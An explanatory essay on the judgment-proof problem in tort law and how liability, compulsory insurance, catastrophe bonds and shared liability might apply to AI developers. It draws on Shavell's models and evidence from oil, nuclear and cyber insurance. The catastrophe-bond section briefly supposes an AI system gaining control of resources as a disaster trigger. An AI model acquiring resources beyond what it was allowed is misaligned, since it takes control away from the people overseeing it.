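# The judgment-proof problem and tort liability for catastrophic AI harms

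## Shavell's model of an injurer who cannot pay

Tort law lets people sue for wrongful harm when no contract covers the matter. A court that finds an injurer liable orders it to pay damages, normally equal to the victim's loss. Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them gives anyone who runs a dangerous activity a reason to prevent accidents. They serve neither purpose if the injurer doesn't have the money to pay them.

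A party is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full the damages it is liable for. The term sometimes means a party with no assets, but economists also apply it to a large, profitable company whose activity could do more harm than the company is worth. People who study artificial intelligence are interested in the problem because the worst accidents they discuss would cost more than any developer could pay. The theory is older than this concern, and its standard examples are oil spills and nuclear plants.

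### How liability deters an injurer who can pay

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, developed much of the theory of the judgment-proof problem. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), he illustrates the problem with an accident that causes a loss of 100 and an injurer who can choose how careful to be.

| | No care | Moderate care | High care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 3 | 6 |
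| Chance of accident | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| Expected harm | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Total cost | 15 | 13 | 14 |

Moderate care gives the lowest total. High care would be safer, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and prevents only 2 more of expected harm. An injurer who faces no liability bears only the cost of care, and so spends nothing on it. If the same injurer must pay 100 after every accident, its expected costs are the totals in the bottom row, so it chooses moderate care out of self-interest. Tort liability deters by making an injurer expect to pay for all the harm it causes.

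Under *strict liability*, the injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under the *negligence rule*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set reasonable care at the moderate level, the injurer faces a certain cost of 3 if it takes that care and an expected cost of 15 if it takes less, so it again takes moderate care. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), negligence is the dominant rule in practice, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. Negligence is harder to administer because judges have to work out the best level of care and what the injurer actually did, whereas under strict liability they need only measure the harm.

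Everything so far concerns the *care level*, which is how much an injurer spends or does to reduce the risk of an activity. The injurer also chooses an *activity level*, which is whether and how much to engage in the activity. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) first developed this distinction, and the two rules affect the activity level differently. Even with moderate care, the activity in the table costs society 13 each time. Under strict liability the injurer bears all 13 and goes ahead only if the activity is worth that much to it. Under negligence a careful injurer bears only the 3 it spends on care, so it will go ahead with an activity worth 5 to it, however rich it is.

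### Too little care, too much activity

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, asked what becomes of these results when the injurer's assets are smaller than the harm. A simple version appears in Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. It assumes a risk-neutral injurer, one that cares only about averages and finds a 10% chance of losing $100,000 exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10,000. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises, but by less and less), h the harm and y the injurer's assets. The social goal is to minimise

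x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the injurer minimises

x + p(x)min(y, h)

because nobody can collect more than y from it. When y is at least h, the two expressions are the same. When y is smaller, the injurer treats every accident as if it did harm of only y.

An injurer whose assets are less than the harm takes too little care. Total cost is lowest where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, or −p′(x)h = 1. The injurer stops where one more dollar of care reduces its own expected payments by one dollar, or −p′(x)y = 1. Because care has diminishing returns, the injurer reaches this point sooner. If its assets equal a tenth of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

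For the same reason, the injurer may engage in an activity when it should not. At any level of care, the activity costs the injurer x + p(x)y and costs society x + p(x)h. An activity whose gain lies between those two sums is profitable for the injurer but a net loss to society. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses just because the utility cannot lose more than its $100 million.

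If the injurer is a company, victims may also be able to claim its income from the activity. The company then stands to lose y plus that income, so it takes somewhat more care. Shavell notes that the main point of the result still holds as long as this larger sum is less than the harm.

The loss of incentive also varies across precautions. A firm that could pay for small and moderate accidents still has the ordinary reasons to prevent them. In the 2002 chapters, Shavell says an owner is most likely to skip measures that help only in the very largest accidents, such as an extra concrete shell around a reactor core. So a company's good record on everyday safety is weak evidence that it has paid for protection against catastrophe.

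### Why the negligence rule reaches poorer injurers

According to Shavell's Proposition 1, injurers with very low assets take no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with assets. Under negligence, injurers with low enough assets ignore the standard and take the same care as they would under strict liability, while those with assets above a threshold take the efficient level of care, x*. This threshold is lower than the harm h, and injurers with assets at the threshold would still take too little care under strict liability.

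The reason is that proper care removes the obligation to pay under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only lowers the chance of having to pay. The injurer therefore complies once x* is less than the lowest expected cost of being careless, x + p(x)y. For an injurer whose assets just equal the harm, carelessness would cost at least x* + p(x*)h, well above x*, so it must start complying at some lower level of assets.

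*The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) had already analysed this advantage of negligence for risk-neutral injurers in a world without liability insurance, and Shavell credits it with the point. His 1986 model adds insurance and separates the decision to engage in an activity from the decision about how much care to take.

To illustrate the thresholds, suppose a firm's activity has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $1 billion would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce expected harm from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, saving society more than it costs. The table gives the firm's own expected cost in billions of dollars, assuming that a court would find the firm negligent if it did not take the precaution.

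| Firm's assets | No precaution, either rule | Precaution, strict liability | Precaution, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 250 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 500 or more | 5 | 3.5 | 1 |

Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has more than $200 billion in assets, because half a percent of its assets must exceed the precaution's $1 billion cost. Under negligence, the threshold is $100 billion, because the comparison is with one percent of assets. A firm with $50 billion in assets would not take the precaution under either rule. It would also go ahead with a project worth $2 billion to it, even though running the project without the precaution costs the world an expected $5 billion.

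The gap between the two thresholds depends on how much risk remains after the precaution is taken. If the precaution eliminated the risk, strict liability and negligence would work equally well. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, an injurer would need ten times the assets under strict liability as under negligence.

A firm's incentive to take a precaution also depends on what the precaution does. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish measures that make an accident less likely from measures that make it less severe. If the $1 billion measure in the example left the 1% chance unchanged but halved the harm to $250 billion, the social saving would still be $2.5 billion. But under strict liability, a firm with $200 billion would gain nothing from the measure, since an accident would take all its assets either way. A firm would need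 $350 billion in assets before the measure was worth taking, more than it would need for one that made the accident less likely.

The same article contains a more serious objection to the ranking of the two rules. In Shavell's model, a negligent injurer pays for any accident it causes. In court, a defendant may avoid liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. In the original example, that is true of half the accidents a careless firm causes. If the firm pays only for the other half, carelessness costs it 0.5% of its assets in expectation, and the negligence threshold rises to $200 billion, the same as under strict liability.

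Shavell keeps the simpler assumption because courts often lack the information to work out how much harm would have occurred even with due care. That is a fair point, but the same lack of information could equally help the defendant. Courts traditionally hold a party liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50%, and in the example the probability that carelessness made the difference is exactly 50%. The $100 billion figure is therefore the favourable case for negligence.

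### Why such injurers do not insure

Liability insurance could fill the gap between what a firm owns and what it might owe, but the injurers with the largest gap have the least reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who might face liability of $100,000. Full cover would protect the $30,000, but 70% of the premium would go towards the other $70,000, which the person would never have paid. If the chance of liability is 1%, a fair premium is $1,000, while going without insurance costs the person $300 on average.

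A risk-neutral injurer in this position never insures, but a risk-averse one, who will pay extra to avoid uncertainty, might. Under strict liability, according to Proposition 2 of the 1986 article, the decision depends on the injurer's assets and on whether insurers can observe care. If insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, risk-averse injurers buy no insurance below a critical level of assets, and above it they buy full cover and take efficient care. If insurers cannot observe care, the critical level is higher, and those who do insure buy only partial cover and generally take the wrong amount of care. This last result reflects *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

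Under negligence, nobody in the model buys insurance. Careful injurers owe nothing, and those with too little money for care to be worthwhile don't find insurance worthwhile either. Shavell allows that some risk-averse injurers might insure if they were unsure how a court would judge their care.

Suppose an insurer would sell the hypothetical firm with $50 billion the full $500 billion of cover at a fair price, and could check that the precaution was in place. The firm would pay $3.5 billion, made up of a $2.5 billion premium and $1 billion for the precaution. If it did nothing, its expected loss would be $0.5 billion. A firm trying to minimize its costs would not buy the cover, which is why proposals to fix the problem often make insurance, or a minimum of assets, compulsory.

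### When care costs money

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as a driver's attention, that does not reduce the injurer's assets. But much of what companies do for safety costs money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that this can change the model's result under strict liability, since a potentially bankrupt injurer may take either too little care or too much.

When an injurer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, money it spends on care before an accident reduces what victims can collect afterwards. As Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, a dollar of care costs such an injurer only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) it would have lost the dollar anyway. Creditors in effect subsidise the precaution. For poor injurers, the subsidy is too small to make up for the missing liability, so they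 still take too little care. As an injurer's assets approach the size of the harm, its care can rise above the efficient level before falling back to it.

Shavell knew of the complication and had included it in a 1983 draft of the article. In a note to the 1986 version, he calls the effect "not important" and says that Summers had overlooked it. In his later reply to Beard, he says more specifically that the effect matters less the lower the probability of harm.

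The invented numbers illustrate this. If the $1 billion comes out of the firm's own assets, the strict-liability threshold falls from $200 billion to $199 billion. Overspending is barely possible. A firm with $499.6 billion would pay $2.51 billion for a precaution that saves society $2.5 billion. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses Shavell's ranking, finding more care under strict liability than under negligence when care is monetary. The example gives the same result if a careless firm pays only for the accidents its carelessness caused, because the threshold is then $199 billion under strict liability and $200 billion under negligence. For catastrophes with a probability of 1% or less, Beard's subsidy is far too small to make the firm with $50 billion take the precaution.

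## Remedies in theory: compulsory insurance, minimum assets and wider liability

The hypothetical firm with $50 billion skips a worthwhile precaution because it has too little to lose. A legislature that wants the precaution taken can put more money at stake, whether the firm's own or someone else's, or it can stop relying on damages. Shavell reviewed these options in the conclusion to his 1986 article, and in 2005 he compared two of them, compulsory insurance and minimum assets, in a single model. He found drawbacks to every option. The main drawback of insurance depends on how well the insurer can observe the firm's precautions.

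### Compulsory insurance

*Compulsory liability insurance* requires anyone who engages in an activity to have insurance against claims by those they harm. A fair premium equals the insurer's expected payout, so a firm with full cover pays in advance for all the harm it can expect to cause. In the $500 billion example, full cover costs $5 billion without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. A firm whose project is worth $2 billion would drop it, as it should.

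The effect on care is less certain, because it depends on whether the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. If it can, it will offer the lower premium only to firms that take the precaution, and a firm will spend $1 billion to save $2.5 billion. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and full cover pays for any accident, so the firm has no financial reason to take the precaution. In Proposition 3 of his 1986 article, Shavell states that compulsory full cover produces efficient care if insurers can observe care, and no care if they can't.

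He imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. Without insurance, it would have $200 million at risk and might pay for frequent inspections and good staff training. With the policy, it might cut back on both unless its premium or coverage depended on them. Insurers can verify a safety device fairly easily but find it much harder to judge how people behave.

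Partial insurance can also lead an injurer to take less care, even when it would not prevent bankruptcy. Shavell gives the example of a person with $200,000 who faces liability of $1 million and buys $500,000 of cover for $30,000. An accident would bankrupt this person with or without the policy, but after paying the premium the person has only $170,000 left to lose and so takes a little less care.

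The effect of compulsory insurance depends heavily on how much cover the law requires. Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a party count its own assets towards the required amount and insure only the shortfall. Under such a statute, a party with too few assets behaves as if it had the required amount, provided insurers can observe its care. A party that already has enough buys no insurance and behaves as before. The table applies this rule to the running example under strict liability, with amounts in billions of dollars.

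| Amount required | Firm's own assets | Expected cost, no precaution | Expected cost, precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 250 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 3.5 |

With a $20 billion requirement, taking the precaution lowers the expected payments of a firm holding $1 billion by only about $0.1 billion, so the firm doesn't take it. The firm with $50 billion meets the requirement from its own assets and is unaffected. Neither firm takes the precaution unless the requirement exceeds $200 billion, the same threshold that applied to a firm's own assets.

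Requiring cover for the full harm would exclude some parties who could not afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than it costs society. Shavell thinks this matters mainly for individuals, whose gains (from driving, for instance) are often not in money, whereas a firm may be able to borrow against its expected profits. He therefore concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms that endanger strangers, if insurers can observe how much care the firms take. He is much less keen on this requirement when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who know of a danger will pay less for the product.

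Shavell also considers the opposite policy, a ban on liability insurance, which the Soviet Union had when he was writing. A risk-averse injurer who cannot insure would lose more in an accident, and so may take more care or avoid the activity. But a ban would not affect a risk-neutral, judgment-proof firm, because it would not buy insurance anyway.

### Minimum assets

A *minimum asset requirement* bars parties from an activity unless their assets exceed a set amount. It involves no insurer, so it creates no moral hazard. It excludes the parties that would take the least care and ignore the largest share of the harm, but it does not improve the care taken by those that remain.

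A minimum asset requirement also excludes some parties that ought to take part in the activity. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but is so unlikely to have an accident that the expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring operators to have $2 million would shut out some who would willingly pay the $100,000 and who might have taken fairly good care even with less than $2 million at stake.

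For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. Suppose the harm is 100 and the state lowers the requirement from 100 to 99. The firms this admits have 99 to lose, so they weigh the harm almost correctly. A few will go ahead with projects worth slightly less than their cost to society, but the loss on each is tiny. Others have projects worth far more than their cost, and society gains the full difference. The state should keep lowering the requirement until the losses from admitting more firms match the gains. If firms can raise capital to meet the requirement, it excludes fewer of them and the best level is higher, though still below the harm as long as raising capital costs something.

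If insurers can observe how careful policyholders are, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement, because it also makes the people it allows to engage in the activity more careful. If they can't, either requirement can do better, and Shavell gives an example of each.

In one example, the harm is 100 and its probability is 0.1 however much care people take, so the expected harm is 10. Two thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and should stay out, while the other third would gain 15 and should take part. The best asset requirement is 50, because people with less than that expect to pay less than 5 in liability and would take part even for the smaller gain. But this requirement also excludes people with assets below 50 who would gain 15. Compulsory insurance for the full 100 costs 10, which deters everyone with the smaller gain and admits anyone with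 the larger gain who can pay the premium. Insurance does better than the asset requirement here because care cannot reduce the risk, so it does no harm if insurance weakens the incentive to take care.

In the other example, the harm is still 100, but spending 2.49 on care cuts its probability from 0.15 to 0.1. People have assets of either 20 or 50 and would gain either 5 or 13 from taking part. Those who would gain 13 should take part and take care, since expected harm and care then total 12.49. With an asset requirement of 50, everyone admitted makes the right choice. People with 50 take care because it lowers their expected payments by 2.5, slightly more than the 2.49 they spend on it, and only those who would gain 13 take part.

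An insurance requirement does worse at any level. People with assets of 20 never take care, and if they take part they do expected harm of 15. A requirement high enough to deter them, about 87, also forces people with assets of 50 to buy cover. After paying the premium, they have less than 46.34 to lose. Care would then save them at most 2.32, which is less than it costs, so they stop taking care. The example depends on a gap of 0.01 between what care costs and what it saves. It shows that insurance can be the worse choice, but not how often it will be.

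### Parents, lenders, regulators and prisons

Courts can also extend liability from the injurer to a parent company, a shareholder or a lender. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the other party has its own assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that runs its subsidiary's safety programme has that control, but a bank that lends to the injurer often doesn't.

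Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, show how making a lender liable can lead a borrower to take less care. In their example, a taxi owner borrows $300 to buy a licence and will earn $200 in fares. An accident does $1,000 of harm, and the owner can spend $18 on care to cut the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the lender has first claim on the licence, the loan is safe and the lender charges no interest. The owner then has $200 to lose, so care is worth $20 and the owner pays for it. If the lender must pay whatever the owner can't, it will demand $389 back instead of $300. That leaves the owner with $111 to lose, and care is no longer worth $18. Liability for outside shareholders has a similar effect, because they would demand a larger share of the company and leave its founder with less.

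But if lenders are always repaid first, an owner can borrow against the fares too, spend the money and leave nothing for victims. Che and Spier would therefore rank lenders ahead of victims only up to a limit, ideally the amount the business needs to borrow. They accept that full lender liability would work if the lender could monitor care accurately. As with insurance, much depends on whether the party that pays can see what the injurer is doing.

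Safety regulation doesn't depend on the firm's assets, since the firm must take the precaution before it may operate. Shavell points out that the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and that a firm that complies still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Suppose a regulator imposed the $1 billion precaution on the firm with $50 billion. Under strict liability, the firm's expected cost would be $1.25 billion. It would still go ahead with a project worth $2 billion to it, even though the project's expected cost to the world would be $3.5 billion.

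Criminal penalties can deter people who would risk their company's assets but not their own freedom. But Shavell notes that punishments such as imprisonment are costly for society to impose. Since every option is imperfect, he suggests that a combination would work best.

### Insurance for AI developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants legislatures to make AI developers carry liability insurance that scales with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, he proposes that the cover required should depend on anticipated capabilities for training and on measured capabilities for deployment. A developer that could not find an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy could not proceed. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil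 (2024) says the developer could instead persuade investors to put up enough excess capital for it to insure itself.

This is close to the rule Shavell modelled, in which assets and insurance cover both count. Shavell assumes that injurers know the odds of an accident. Weil worries that some developers will underrate them, so he has an additional reason for the rule, which is to involve a more cautious decision-maker. The self-insurance option weakens that safeguard, because an overconfident developer with equally confident investors would never have to convince an insurer.

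Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues for relying on insurers rather than independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify developers under a government licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, much as issuers of securities shopped for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims, and one that is too strict loses the client. The government would set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but would not have to judge which models were safe.

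Weil admits that premiums are unlikely to reflect the most extreme risks. An insurer can lose no more than its own capital, so it too is judgment-proof if a catastrophe is large enough. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

He also argues that the precautions that reduce insurable losses, such as tighter security against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents, are largely the same ones that reduce the risk of catastrophe. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which safeguards and containment failed in ways that he thinks would also matter in a catastrophe. The overlap is plausible for those measures, but it doesn't extend to precautions that help only in the largest accidents, such as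 Shavell's extra concrete shell around a reactor core. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would value the $1 billion precaution in the running example at about $0.1 billion.

Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. His *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argued for such cover based on nuclear power. His newer version, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), applies only to the few developers with the most capable models and only to specified catastrophic risks. Each developer would need roughly $2 billion or more of cover, and the policy could not exclude harms such as failures of critical infrastructure. That condition matters because insurers are otherwise withdrawing cover for AI harms. By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers'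 requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

Trout would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement from its own assets or through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout thinks even a firm with ample assets would gain from having to insure, because an outside insurer could also correct for overconfidence, the race for market share and rivals' tendency to leave safety research to each other. On Shavell's reasoning, such a firm would gain nothing from the requirement.

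Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much beyond $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they did not, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would profit from safety research that helped all of them. He prefers to combine this with strict liability. Under negligence, courts tend to judge care against industry practice, so an insurer with a monopoly could hold down claims by keeping the industry's standards low. This risk is a disadvantage of negligence to weigh against its advantage in Shavell's model.

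Pricing is the most obvious difficulty. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the record of cyber insurers that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout concedes that this is a serious challenge, but replies that insurers can make particular safeguards a condition of cover, and that even crude premiums, based on the size of a company's operations, would discourage excessive activity. In Shavell's terms, crude premiums would curb a company's activity level but would not lead it to take more care.

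The amount of cover is a bigger problem. With a $2 billion policy, the precaution in the running example reduces the insurer's expected claims by $10 million, a hundredth of the precaution's cost. Trout suggests that safety efforts probably stop responding to liability beyond a certain level of damage, in which case a modest limit would do little harm. In Shavell's model, however, care keeps rising until the injurer has the whole harm at stake. If Shavell is right, a $2 billion mutual would have to rely on its engineers and conditions of cover, because its premiums could not pay for the precaution. Trout has separately proposed, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that the government indemnify developers, for a fee, against risks that no insurer will take.

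### Rivals and investors

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that rival developers cover whatever the responsible firm can't pay. A formula would set each rival's share according to how risky it is, and might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman hopes this would lead developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an antitrust exemption if they needed one.

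Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, so together they have $250 billion at stake. The $1 billion precaution at one of them would lower their combined expected losses by $1.25 billion, so as a group they should want it. But the firm that has to take it still saves only $0.25 billion, so the other four would have to contribute or put pressure on it, and each would rather leave that to the others. They would also need to check that the precaution was in place. The formula is little help, since computing power and revenue measure how much a firm does and not how carefully it does it.

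Making rivals share liability can also give the responsible firm a reason to take less care. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay nothing until that firm has exhausted its own assets, though he allows that it might sometimes be better to keep the firm in business. He notes that the scheme would do little if courts rarely find developers liable. The combined assets available are also limited. In a comment on his own summary, Weil estimated that making several parties jointly liable raises the largest harm they could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

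*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds in capital markets. Investors put money into a separate fund as collateral, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the fund pays out and the investors lose some or all of their money. The money is set aside before any disaster, whereas an insurer only promises to pay. The return would depend partly on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

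It is difficult to define the disaster that triggers payment. A court judgment is an accurate trigger but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would release the money quickly, but someone has to specify in advance which events indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry avoids disputes over which company was responsible, but it weakens each company's incentive to be safe.

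The bonds would also be small. Reti and Weil assume that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. Together, those payments would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral at a return of 10% to 14%. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, and that regulators could make the bonds compulsory. Even $5 billion is only 1% of the harm in the running example.

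Reti and Weil say that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors might also refuse because they couldn't price the risk, or because they didn't want a bond likely to fail at the same time as their technology shares fell.

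## What has been observed in hazardous industries and in AI

If Shavell's model is right, dangerous work should shift to firms with few assets, and requiring those firms to put up money should either make them safer or drive them out of the industry. Economists have looked for both effects in hazardous industries. No AI catastrophe has yet tested the model, so the evidence on AI comes from company finances, insurance contracts and statutes.

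### Moving hazards into small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a company time to protect its assets by handing the dangerous task to a separate small firm, which may have little money, or may no longer exist, by the time workers fall ill and sue. Their regressions cover small firms' entry into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They link the change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and suggest that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem.

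Counts of new firms cannot show that any one company spun off a particular task. Small firms also multiply for other reasons, such as cheaper outsourcing, and a regression can control only for the reasons that researchers have measured. The entry of small firms does not show that accidents became more common, either.

A later study of pollution, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, measured accidents directly by comparing unintended releases across US states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that a state's pollution record affects which liability rule it adopts. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. This fits Shavell's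 prediction about care better than the claim that many new firms formed.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

The clearest evidence comes from oil and gas. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to post a bond or buy insurance against environmental costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose to comply last. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timetable to measure the law's effects.

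Many small producers left. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives the percentage of firms leaving the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Firm size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

Boomhower estimates that the bonding requirement raised the exit rate across all firms by about 5 to 7 percentage points in its first year. Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once they were bonded. About 16% of leases held by the smallest 60% changed hands that year, compared with 9% in adjacent years. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, though some high-cost production stopped altogether.

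Pollution fell too. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the requirement and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the drop came from small drillers, while large ones showed no meaningful change. Some small drillers improved their practices, and those with the worst records left. Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well, fell by 69% per active rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

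The results for exit and output are the most reliable, because they rest on the staggered deadlines and because exits in Louisiana did not jump at the same time. The blowout figures are less reliable. They cover the whole state, so they do not show which firms became safer, and they compare the years before and after the law passed, so other changes could have affected them. Boomhower checked the state's other rule changes in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

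The Texas data are good evidence that judgment-proof firms act differently when they have money at stake. But the harms were small and frequent enough for a bond to cover a meaningful share of them. Plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The data don't show how a firm would respond to a bond covering a hundredth of a very rare loss.

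Some firms can get rid of a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, 2026) found that low-revenue US wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. The transferred wells go on producing similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. Smaller firms may run old wells more cheaply, so not every sale is an escape from liability. An AI developer could similarly license a risky application to a company with few assets, although victims might still sue the developer over the underlying model.

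### Insurance for reactors and for computer networks

US nuclear power has had a form of compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each large reactor site to carry $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, payable in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps liability at that total. Above the cap, Congress has promised only to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide. Payment comes through the operator's cover, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part.

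Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The second layer of coverage under the Price-Anderson Act, which reactor operators fund jointly, has never been used. The Act shows that private insurers will cover part of a catastrophic risk if the state limits their exposure and the industry shares the rest. It is much weaker evidence that insurance makes reactors safer, because federal inspectors also supervise the plants. The Act caps liability at $16 billion, so operators are judgment-proof by law for losses above that, however rich they are.

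CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily to AI. A reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. That is a serious problem for insuring the businesses that use AI, but less so for insuring developers, since there are fewer leading developers than reactors and regulators know who they are. But with so few developers, each would have to contribute a large amount. Five developers would each need to contribute more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool.

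Cyber insurance is the less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers failed to improve security because they could not assess the risks they were insuring. Most companies had no duty to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

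Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how a client had set up its defences, and brokers and clients resisted anything more intrusive. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and a client that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance. Claims files were also poor evidence of which safeguards worked, because lawyers sometimes kept investigators from recording which ones had been in place, in case the information came up in court.

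Insurers may still have done some good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their caution with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, standard in industry. The two accounts are compatible because insurers can spread a simple safeguard that people already understand. But Schwarcz and Wolff point out that there is little agreement on what the equivalent safeguard for AI would be.

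Trout accepts that insurers sometimes fail as regulators but argues that much depends on their market. Cyber insurers competed for many varied clients. The mutual insurer he proposes for AI developers would have few members, so it could study each one closely, and no competitor could lure them away with an easier questionnaire. He adds that solvency rules already make insurers plan for rare disasters, since European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. His reply is stronger on the complaint about competition than on the complaint about data, because a monopoly insurer would have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than anyone else.

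### Which AI companies could pay?

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the harm. Trout used $20 billion as his test because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but according to one report it lost $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion. Either might have been able to pay by raising more capital,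 provided the accident did not scare investors away.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He argued for such insurance with company founders Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. He says the company did not fund the later article. The article's finding on the largest firms surprised him, and it weakens one of the standard arguments for requiring them to insure.

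His figures for Anthropic are far out of date. The company went public on 19 November 2026 in an offering of about $81 billion and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It could very probably raise $20 billion now.

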